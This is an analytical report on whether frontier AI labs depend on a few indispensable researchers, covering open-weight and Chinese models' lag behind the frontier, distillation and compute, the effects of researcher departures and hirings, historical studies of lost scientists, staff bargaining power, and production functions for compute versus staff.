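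xAI bought more of what it needed. Its founders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other labs, so its 28 months show how quickly experienced people can build a new organisation, not how long newcomers take to learn. It also used an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, about 125 times its figure for R1. A month after Grok 4, OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 2.6 points higher with perhaps an eighth as much compute. Both American figures are speculative, but unless they are badly wrong, xAI had to make up for less efficient methods with hardware.

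Moonshot used about $4.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations for Kimi K2 Thinking, nearly the same number as DeepSeek used for R1. CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release and saw a growing number of Chinese companies working at that level. The leading Chinese company has kept changing. DeepSeek V4 was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by April 2026. A few months later, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was then probably the most capable open-weight model in the world, according to CAISI (2026). Moonshot overtook it in July. If one team had know-how that the others couldn't get, the lead should have changed less often.

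Z.ai was slower, taking seven years to reach the position that Moonshot reached in about three. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019, and it released its first language models in 2021.

Mistral AI was also founded in 2023 and has not reached the frontier, even though its founders had trained large models at DeepMind and Meta. Five months after its founding, it released a small model that scored 111 on Epoch AI's index, 15 points below the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 alone, but Epoch AI has found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 came from the United States. A lack of experienced leads can't easily explain Mistral's result. It had far less compute than the largest American labs, but it also put much of its effort into small, cheap models and may never have seriously tried to build the most capable one.

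### How far behind the followers are in late 2026

The most recent estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026). Raschka measures the time between the day a model's weights became public and the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. The scores come from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its main index changes its tests between versions, so Raschka uses its Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale.

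Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by then Fable 5.2 was in front with 368. The lag was 52 days when Moonshot unveiled the model on 23 October, the date reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), and 64 days when it released the weights on 4 November. All three figures are correct, but they mean little without their dates because the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

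Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon is one of the largest owners of AI chips, whereas American export controls limit what Kimi's developer, Moonshot, can buy. Owning compute is evidently not enough to catch up quickly, which supports the talent thesis. The support is weaker because Amazon rents much of its compute to customers, and nobody outside the company knows how much the Ergo team got.

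The choice of test matters even more than the choice of date. Moonshot's previous flagship, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026, and people have measured its lag in at least eight ways. scaling01 made most of these estimates, but the front-end coding result comes from Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and the Progress Index figure comes from Raschka.

| Measure | Months Kimi K3 was behind |
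|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding test | 0 (ahead of Fable 5) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, nearest models | 1.2–1.6 |
| Same index, fitted trends | 2.9 |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index, when the weights came out | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, nearest models | 4.4–5.3 |
| Same index, fitted trends | 6.1 |
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | More than 7 |
| Forecast of when Moonshot or Z.ai will match Mythos Preview | 6.6–12.5 |

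The last row forecasts when a Chinese lab will reach the best American level, whereas the other rows are based on when American labs had reached Kimi K3's level. A backward-looking lag leaves out everything that followers haven't matched yet, so it is usually shorter than a forward-looking one.

Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Intelligence Index, by scaling01's count, and Kimi K3 is good at both. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for harder tests, but it is imprecise. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's preliminary score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the interval alone covers almost four months of progress, so the difference between an estimate of three months and one of six may not mean much.

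Averages over longer periods are steadier. Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months from January to May 2026, up from three months from 2023 to October 2025. But its method favors the open models, because it resamples the test scores many times and counts an open model as level with a closed one if the open model wins in as few as 5 percent of the samples. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI also reports an average gap of eight points, which comes to nearly seven months at 14 points a year.

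Chinese models, open or closed, have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found recent open models four to seven months behind on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks models can complete. The length of task that closed models can handle has been doubling every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can do tasks $2^{4.4/5.5} = 1.74$ times as long as open models can.

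It isn't clear whether followers are catching up. Epoch AI and the LessWrong analysis both find that the lag has widened since 2025, while AISI finds that it has narrowed on hacking. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin extended a trend in the Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe the result, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed at just under five months throughout. Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December was 93 days.

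scaling01 made the opposite mistake, suggesting that once American labs released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, all talk of catching up would stop. Kimi K3.1 Pro equalled Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index within two months.

In general ability, the best open-weight and Chinese models are probably three to eight months behind the frontier. The low estimate comes from public tests and release dates, and the high one from private tests. Neither fully accounts for models that American labs haven't released.

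### Can a lab catch up with a tenth of the compute?

In an April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers three ways labs with little compute can keep up: inventing better techniques, copying other people's, and training on the outputs of stronger models. Each helps a small lab compete only if it helps that lab more than it helps the large ones. If every lab becomes twice as efficient, a lab with ten times the compute keeps its tenfold advantage.

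DeepSeek has invented techniques of its own, including a form of attention that needs much less memory and an RL method called GRPO. Small labs also have good reason to try risky ideas that could save compute, since a failed run wastes less compute than it would at a lab whose runs are many times larger. But small labs can run fewer large experiments, and some inventions save more compute in larger runs. Epoch AI notes that the most important advances, such as modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, and it expects labs with more compute to stay ahead on invention.

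Copying frontier results is cheaper than producing them first, because researchers gossip, change jobs and work backwards from what rivals publish. But the large labs copy too, and open-weight models are especially easy for them to study. Epoch AI cites an estimate that when other companies working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 percent. That benefit is considerable, but it hardly sounds like enough to replace nine-tenths of a compute budget. MiniMax and Z.ai have also spent far more on experiments than on final training runs, and they wouldn't need many experiments of their own if they could simply copy.

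Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps small labs the most. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which is less than a thousandth of the text in Olmo 3's main pretraining run. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6 percent on AIME, a maths competition, compared with R1's 79.8 percent. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which could amount to 100 billion tokens.

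Distillation has limits, though. A version of R1 with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent on AIME, so a small model can't learn everything a larger one can do. Distilled models may also do well on some tests and badly on others. A leading lab can keep its best model private so that rivals can't distill it. Reasoning well across many kinds of task still seems to require large-scale RL. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab get close to the frontier with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

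Epoch AI therefore concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, but admits its evidence is thin. The conclusion is more fragile than it looks, because the savings from distillation, copying and invention multiply. If distillation cut a small lab's compute needs by a factor of four, copying and invention together would need to cut them by only another factor of 2.5 to close the tenfold gap. Epoch AI gives no figure for either.

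Events since April fit the conclusion if "compete" means taking the lead. The United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China 10 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. With about a seventh as much compute as the United States, Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier but haven't taken the lead.

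### Following and leading

These lags are weak evidence that frontier skill is common, because a follower can skip much of the work of choosing between uncertain ideas. DeepSeek, an 18-month-old company, matched o1-preview in four months, but by then every lab knew from o1 that RL for reasoning worked and roughly how well. OpenAI had not known this when it started, and a lab that put a large share of its compute into the approach before o1 might have got nothing for it.

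But R1 wasn't pure imitation. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the method it used to train R1, in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so DeepSeek couldn't simply train on it. The company evidently had people who could run large-scale RL and had already been working on part of the problem. We can't know whether they would have built a reasoning model that year without o1's example.

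Distillation makes it harder to infer developers' skill from a model's score, because the model can acquire an ability that its developers wouldn't have known how to produce. One sign of distillation would be an uneven profile, with good results on topics where a stronger model answers questions and poor results where it refuses. Kimi K3 had something like this profile. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2 percent on a test of writing software exploits, while the top American models averaged 76.2. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. But the test had only 41 tasks, and Moonshot may not have trained for them. Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of the same model, and Franzen lists software security among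 its strengths.

Better evidence of the ability to lead would be a new result from a lab with little compute that labs with more compute then copied. GRPO is a modest example, since researchers at many other organisations now use it or a variant. A stronger example would be a new kind of training, as important as reasoning was in 2024, that appeared first at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index has been American, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the American labs had the most compute as well as many of the most experienced people.

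Another test is how fast followers progress when the leaders stop releasing their best models, since followers can't train on the outputs of models they can't use. If Chinese progress slows whenever American labs hold a model back, and speeds up a few months after each release, the followers depend heavily on the leaders' outputs. If it continues at the same rate, they don't. Kimi K3.1 Pro isn't decisive evidence either way, because the 52 days between Fable 5.1 and its release were probably too few for a new pretraining run, but they were enough to collect a few billion tokens and train an existing model on them.

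The difference matters when judging whether the leading labs' researchers are a chokepoint. Suppose that all of them stopped work at once and that the best followers were six months behind. If the followers kept up their old pace, they would reach the old frontier after six months, and the world would lose six months of progress. But if they slowed to half that pace once they reached it, the loss would be 15 months after two years and would keep growing. Catch-up lags provide an estimate of the first six months but not of the pace after that, because the followers have always had somebody ahead of them.

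## Checking what happens when key researchers leave, arrive or threaten to leave

Leading AI labs lose important researchers every year, sometimes several on the same day. If a few people are indispensable, a lab should slow down when they leave, and the lab that hires them should speed up. Tracking these changes tests whether they are indispensable more directly than pay or head counts do, because it measures the work itself. Recent departures have done little visible damage, but it is too early to judge most of them.

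### What spoils the test

When a researcher resigns, the lab has already done most of the work on the next model it releases. If a model takes a year to get from the first experiments to release, and the research lead leaves eight weeks before the release, they were there for 44 of the 52 weeks.

Researchers also tend to leave labs that are already in trouble, so a slowdown after they go may have the same cause as their leaving. A recovery may only mean that the lab had already begun to fix its problems. The effect of hiring famous researchers is also hard to separate from the effect of compute, because a company that hires them usually buys more hardware at about the same time.

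A moderate effect would also be hard to see. The frontier on Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If a departure slows a lab by a fraction $f$, then $t$ years after the inherited work runs out, the lab's shortfall is

$$\text{points lost} = 14\,f\,t$$

Kimi K3's preliminary score was uncertain by about two points either way. If a departure halved a lab's pace, the lab would be two points behind where it would otherwise have been in less than four months. If the departure cut the pace by 10 percent, falling that far behind would take 17 months, and even then nobody would know exactly what the lab would have scored otherwise. Model scores can therefore show a collapse fairly soon, but a smaller loss could go undetected for years.

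### Google DeepMind in 2026

In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-lead of its Gemini models, to OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic the same week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). On 5 August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat to found Discovery Loop. Dean and Vinyals both described themselves online as Gemini co-leads (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind shakeup*), so Google had lost three people with that title in about seven weeks.

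Demis Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind on the same day as Jeff Dean's exit from Google. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). The fall looks like investors' estimate of what the changes would cost, but it doesn't show how much was due to Dean's exit and how much to Hassabis's change of role. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google said the two changes were unconnected.

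Google's models then improved a lot. On 30 September, eight weeks after Dean left, Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index on 27 October and gave Argon 50 on the new version, so scores from before and after that date aren't comparable. On 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try, took first place with 59, one point ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Gemini 4 Neon followed on 18 November and came third (Constantin, *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, 2026).

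The scores are weak evidence that Google did better without its co-leads, because it released these models eight, 12 and 15 weeks after the August departures and had said before then that it had already started training Gemini 4. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has the best claim to be Gemini 4's research lead, also stayed. He was already in charge of that model when he took over DeepMind in August. Peers argues in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had really been running the lab day to day. Hassabis likewise told staff, in a message that he and Pichai made public in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and the other leads "for a while".

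DeepMind's troubles also began while all the co-leads were still there. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, but Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that its intended successor, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release deadlines. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding, and one dated the mistake to summer 2025. By August 2026 coding had become a "big focus". Argon solved 57 percent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, compared with about 4 percent for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

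A change of priorities explains this recovery better than the departures do. Leads may still matter, because setting priorities is part of their job. But if three experienced co-leads can miss the importance of coding for a year, an employer can't assume that a famous team will choose the right priorities.

Google also kept some access to the people who left. It is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, supplies it with cloud computing and plans to work with it on machine-learning systems. The summer's events are good evidence that Gemini could continue for a few months without Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. We don't yet know whether Google will choose equally good methods for the generation after Gemini 4.

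The AlphaFold team has been shrinking for longer. Nolan reports that 13 of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. A slowdown in the lab's later protein research would partly reflect DeepMind's own decision to move most of the paper's authors to other projects, including Gemini and nuclear fusion, so it would be hard to tell how much the departures mattered.

### Labs that lost their founders

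Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders. About half of the founding group had left by the time SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and the press reported that the last of Musk's co-founders left in March. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was less than three months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. On the Intelligence Index of October 2026, xAI had no model in the top six. Anthropic and OpenAI made the top five, and Google made the sixth.

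The slip in ranking fits the talent thesis, especially because xAI kept building data centres while its founders left. But xAI had also changed owners and dismissed some researchers, and its work hasn't collapsed. The head of Artificial Analysis told Nolan in August that xAI's best model still ranked above anything Google had released. In October Grok 4.7 scored 1,638 on a test of professional office work, slightly ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,609.

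Thinking Machines Lab has lost four co-founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI. Lilian Weng left in July 2026, saying that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health, and days later Axios relayed a report that she was rejoining OpenAI. Beyond the co-founders, Joshua Gross, who built the company's main product, was the fifth member of the founding team to join Meta, according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions*. These losses must have hurt, but the company was less than a year old when Tulloch left, so there is hardly any earlier progress to compare its later pace with.

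Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, some of whom had worked on GPT-3. OpenAI still produced GPT-4, the best model in the world when it came out in March 2023. A year later Anthropic matched it with Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI might have moved faster if Amodei's group had stayed, but it kept its lead for the next two years without them.

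Anthropic's rise is stronger evidence that experienced people matter. The group that left OpenAI to found it matched GPT-4 in about three years, once investors had paid for the compute. The difference between the two labs makes sense if know-how is what matters. Researchers take their know-how to a new employer, but colleagues who worked beside a lead for years have learned much of it too. A departure can therefore help the new lab a great deal while doing the old one little harm.

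### Meta's new team

Meta's hiring drive, which included nine-figure pay offers, is the largest test of what newly hired researchers can do. The hiring began in July 2025, and the new lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out nine months later. In September 2026 the fourth model in that series, Muse Spark 1.3, ranked third on the Intelligence Index, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Meta introduced Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full on 12 October, about 15 months after the hiring began.

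The results look poor when Meta's Muse Wonder is compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, but a third of the 21-point gap comes from Anthropic's later progress. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) gives Muse Wonder 44 points, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65. Both scores come from the rebuilt index, so they are comparable. However, Fable 5.2 came out in November, and the leading score was 58 when Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index in late October.

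Muse Wonder wasn't Meta's best model either. Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the old index at its launch, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5 (Chen, 2026, *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*). On the new index, where 60 percent of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and no Meta model reached the top six. Muse Wonder Full presumably scored 50 or less, which would put it at least eight points behind. Meta may have tuned its models for public tests, or the new science and coding tasks may have suited them less. Meta was near the frontier in October 2026, though the size of the gap depends on the test used.

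It is hard to tell what produced Meta's progress. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes a complete overhaul that began 14 months earlier, and says the company trained the models at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. Meta attributes the models' good results on unfamiliar tasks to larger and stronger base models, which probably took a lot more compute. *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026) describes the models as a test of Meta's spending on both researchers and infrastructure.

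Still, Meta already had one of the world's largest collections of GPUs when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and that model disappointed, so hardware alone wasn't enough. The new staff probably made a real difference, along with the new organisation and software that came with them. The number of new staff can't explain the improvement, because Meta lost slightly more research scientists than it hired in the year to August 2026. Several of the most expensive recruits left, and the models kept improving.

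Two simpler cases would separate the effect of people from the effect of compute. A company could buy a cluster like Prometheus and run it with its existing staff, or it could hire Meta's recruits and give them only the hardware Meta had in 2024. Nobody has tried either on this scale.

### How long to wait

How long to wait before judging the effect of a move depends on how much of the lab's next model comes from work done before it. Meta took nine months to release anything from its new team, and leading labs sometimes keep a finished model private for months. For departures, the table allows a year for the earlier work to run out and six more months for a large slowdown to show. For arrivals, it allows 15 months, the time Meta took to reach Muse Wonder.

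| Move | When it happened | Earliest fair judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's group leaves OpenAI | 2020–21 | Already possible |
| Meta hires for its new lab | From July 2025 | October 2026 |
| xAI's last co-founders leave | March 2026 | September 2027 |
| Shazeer leaves Google | June 2026 | December 2027 |
| Shazeer joins OpenAI | June 2026 | September 2027 |
| Weng leaves Thinking Machines | July 2026 | January 2028 |
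| Dean, Vinyals and Le leave Google | August 2026 | February 2028 |

Labs now release models faster than they used to, so a one-year allowance may be too long. It would have to be under three months before Gemini 4 Carbon could count as a model made without the researchers who left in August. However, a 10 percent slowdown would take almost a year longer to show than the table allows.

### Deaths, dismissals and bombs

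Historians of science and economists have found better ways than reading press releases to test how much losing a researcher matters. They look for losses unrelated to how well the work was going, then compare the people or departments affected with similar ones that weren't.

*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, estimates the effect of losing a key researcher by studying the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. It compares them with the co-authors of similar scientists who had not died. After a star scientist's death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and didn't recover.

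The fall was larger among co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star. Working in the same place as the star made little difference, which suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt co-authors more than losing the star's help in the laboratory. A loss of this size is real but not severe. A lab that slowed by 5 to 8 percent would take roughly two to three years to fall two points behind on Epoch AI's index. Nobody could therefore have detected such an effect at DeepMind yet.

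The 5 to 8 percent leaves out the star's own work, which stopped completely. Suppose a research lead personally accounts for 3 percent of a lab's progress, and close colleagues for another 30 percent. If the lead leaves and the colleagues become 8 percent less productive, the lab loses the lead's 3 percent plus 2.4 percent from the colleagues, or 5.4 percent. The lead's own share could be much larger than 3 percent, since one good decision about a training run affects everyone's work. The study of deaths doesn't measure that share.

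A later study by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), found that a star's death also had a benefit. Collaborators published less in the star's field, but outsiders published more, and an unusual number of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's approach. A research lead has more power than an eminent biologist to hold back rival ideas, because the lead helps decide which experiments get compute. Some labs may therefore gain from a lead's departure, at least if somebody there has a better idea that the lead kept rejecting.

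Fabian Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) is more relevant to comparing talent with compute, because it compares the loss of people with the loss of physical facilities. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, from German universities, and in the Second World War Allied bombing destroyed university buildings. Some science departments lost many people but few buildings, while for others it was the reverse. Waldinger followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980.

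Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by about 0.05. If departments' output follows a bell curve, an average department would fall from the 50th percentile to the 42nd after losing the scientists, but only to the 48th after losing the buildings. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals was still visible in 1980, almost half a century later, partly because departments that had lost good scientists went on to hire weaker ones.

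This evidence supports the talent thesis less strongly than it first appears to, because buildings are a poor stand-in for compute. A mathematician whose office burns down can work at home, but nobody can pretrain a large model without a cluster. The government also drove many of the dismissed scientists out of the country, so German departments couldn't hire them back as a lab might rehire a lead who has gone to a rival.

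Departments were much smaller than frontier labs. One person is 5 percent of a department of 20 professors, but only about 0.02 percent of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300. Labs also have deputies, shared code and written records of past experiments, while a professor's research programme may depend on one person's knowledge. These differences suggest that one resignation should have little effect on a lab.

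The right comparison may be with a lab's leads alone. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1. If they made most of the important choices, each was 5.6 percent of the main decision-makers, about the same share as one professor out of 20. In that case, the university results apply better to a lab that loses two or three leads than the difference in size suggests, though the lab can still promote people who have watched the leads at work.

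Waldinger's finding about later hiring probably applies here too, since researchers often choose a job for the people they will work with. Dean recruited Vinyals to Google in 2013 and recruited him away again in 2026. Two more AlphaFold researchers followed Jumper to Anthropic. If such chains continue, the first departure may do much less harm than the departures it sets off.

The same dismissals also provide evidence about arrivals. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger (2014) compared US patenting in two groups of fields, the specialties of chemists who had fled to the United States and those of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields, mostly because new people entered those fields rather than because existing inventors became more productive. A lab that hires a famous researcher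 may also get more from the people who follow than from the researcher's own work. But this took years in chemistry, and Meta's recruits had been there for only 15 months when Muse Wonder came out.

### One researcher, a team and a whole workforce

Researchers can affect a lab without leaving it, if their employer believes they might. A threat is worth giving in to when

$$p\,V > K$$

where $p$ is the chance that they will really go, $V$ is what the employer would lose, and $K$ is the cost of what they are asking for. Take a researcher whose loss would cost $50 million and who is 90 percent likely to leave. The employer should give up no more than $45 million to keep them. A team of 20 might be only 30 percent likely to leave together, but if its loss would cost $2 billion, the threat is worth $600 million. If the whole staff of an $80 billion company threatened to quit and the company would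 be worthless without them, even a 5 percent chance would justify a concession of $4 billion.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Monday, Microsoft had offered him a new research group and said it had jobs for OpenAI's staff too. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By Wednesday, OpenAI had announced his return, with a mostly new board.

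Conditions strongly favoured the staff. Microsoft owned the data centres that OpenAI used and had a licence to its technology, so people could have gone back to work quickly. Nine-tenths of the company signed, so no individual stood out. A planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion gave employees a strong motive to act and meant the board risked a very large loss. The main investors also wanted Altman back, so $K$ was small for everyone except the directors who had to resign. The episode doesn't show that staff could win against a company's managers and investors together. It also isn't much evidence of scarce talent, because almost any firm would stop working if nine-tenths of its employees walked out.

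Google's staff had far less success against the company's April 2026 agreement to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. More than 580 employees, some of them senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to reconsider. The signatories were about 0.3 percent of Alphabet's roughly 190,000 employees, and they did not threaten to leave. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of internal protest. Nolan reports no concession on the agreement itself.

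In May, a group in DeepMind's London office began a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognise it voluntarily and instead offered talks through Britain's conciliation service. A union could solve the coordination problem, because members can vote to act together and nobody has to act first alone. The two sides were still arguing over which employees it would cover, and Google could still shift work to California if the union covered only London staff.

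In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, accusing them of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The case shows how vulnerable small groups of staff can be. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reports that the three dispute the accusation and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

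Whatever its reason for dismissing the three safety researchers, OpenAI evidently thought it could do without them. A company that believed its next model depended on them would have tried harder to settle the dispute. But losing safety researchers might make a model more dangerous without delaying it, and capability indices would not measure that danger. The three also said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, the dismissals have made another joint protest harder to organise.

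A team of research leads probably has the most leverage for its size. It can agree on a plan in private, and if everyone who understands a training run leaves together, nobody remains to teach their replacements. ByteDance's practice of keeping two similar teams in its most important areas is a sensible defence against this. The team also needs somewhere to go, and only a handful of companies can offer leads as much compute as they already have. Otherwise, the team could found a start-up if investors will pay for the hardware.

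A lead who threatens to leave halfway through a large training run, or just before a share offering, can cause far more trouble than one who resigns after a release. According to Axios, some researchers think they will earn a premium for their skills only for a limited time, because AI systems may take over more of the work. Researchers who believe this have a reason to use their bargaining power soon.

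Leverage over one employer is different from leverage over the whole field. The OpenAI staff could threaten their board because Microsoft was ready to employ them, but they would have continued the same research there. Researchers who wanted to delay frontier AI couldn't use a rival's job offer, because they would still be advancing the field if they took it. They would have to stop working, persuade leads at other labs to do the same, and live on their savings. Many of them now have enough savings, but getting the other leads to agree would be harder, because a lab whose leads kept working would gain whenever a rival's leads stopped.

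## Measuring how far computing power can replace researchers

When researchers leave a lab or refuse to work, their employer can try to compensate with more compute. It might run twenty carelessly chosen experiments where a good researcher would have run two, and keep whatever works. If that were a cheap way to make progress, even very rare researchers would have little leverage over their employers. Economists study such trade-offs with a production function, an equation that relates an organisation's output to its inputs. A frontier lab's output is research progress, and its two main inputs are research compute and staff.

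### Complements and substitutes

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is research effort, $K$ is research compute and $H$ is the number of staff. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to staff. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, sets how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. Economists call the inputs complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}H^{1-\gamma}$.) More research effort makes a lab's algorithms improve faster,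 though the gain may be less than proportional if people duplicate each other's work.

Suppose compute and staff have equal weight and a lab starts with one unit of each. The table shows how much more compute the lab would need to maintain its old pace after losing some staff.

| Staff lost | $\sigma = 2.58$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | $\sigma = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% more | 11% more | 12% more | No amount is enough |
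| 50% | 62% more | 100% more | 169% more | No amount is enough |
| 90% | 151% more | 900% more | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The elasticity has an enormous effect on the estimate when a lab loses most of its staff, but little effect when it loses a tenth of them, unless the elasticity is close to zero. Unfortunately, the formula is least reliable for large losses. With an elasticity of 2.58, it implies that a lab with no staff would still do about a third of its old research, which is absurd unless AI systems are doing the work.

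Until recently, nobody had a good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI making this point and giving 0.7 as an example from outside AI. That figure is an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, which may have little in common with AI research.

### Inferring the elasticity from what labs buy

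Outsiders can't observe research effort, so Whitfill and Wu infer $\sigma$ from labs' purchases. If a lab tries to do its research as cheaply as possible, it will use more of whichever input has become relatively cheaper. How much more depends on $\sigma$:

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The cost of an employee is $w$, the price of compute is $r$, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The last term is a constant, so the elasticity $\sigma$ is the slope of a line through the data. With an elasticity of 2.58, a 10 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 28 percent more compute per employee, because $1.1^{2.58} = 1.28$. With an elasticity near zero, compute per employee hardly changes.

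This equation treats an operation in 2014 as equal to an operation in 2024. But a useful experiment may need more compute as frontier models grow, since results from tiny models don't always hold for large ones. Whitfill and Wu therefore try a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

$T$ is the compute the lab uses to train its models, and $x$ allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. The equation for compute per employee then becomes

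$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{H}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + (1-\sigma)\ln T + \text{constant}$$

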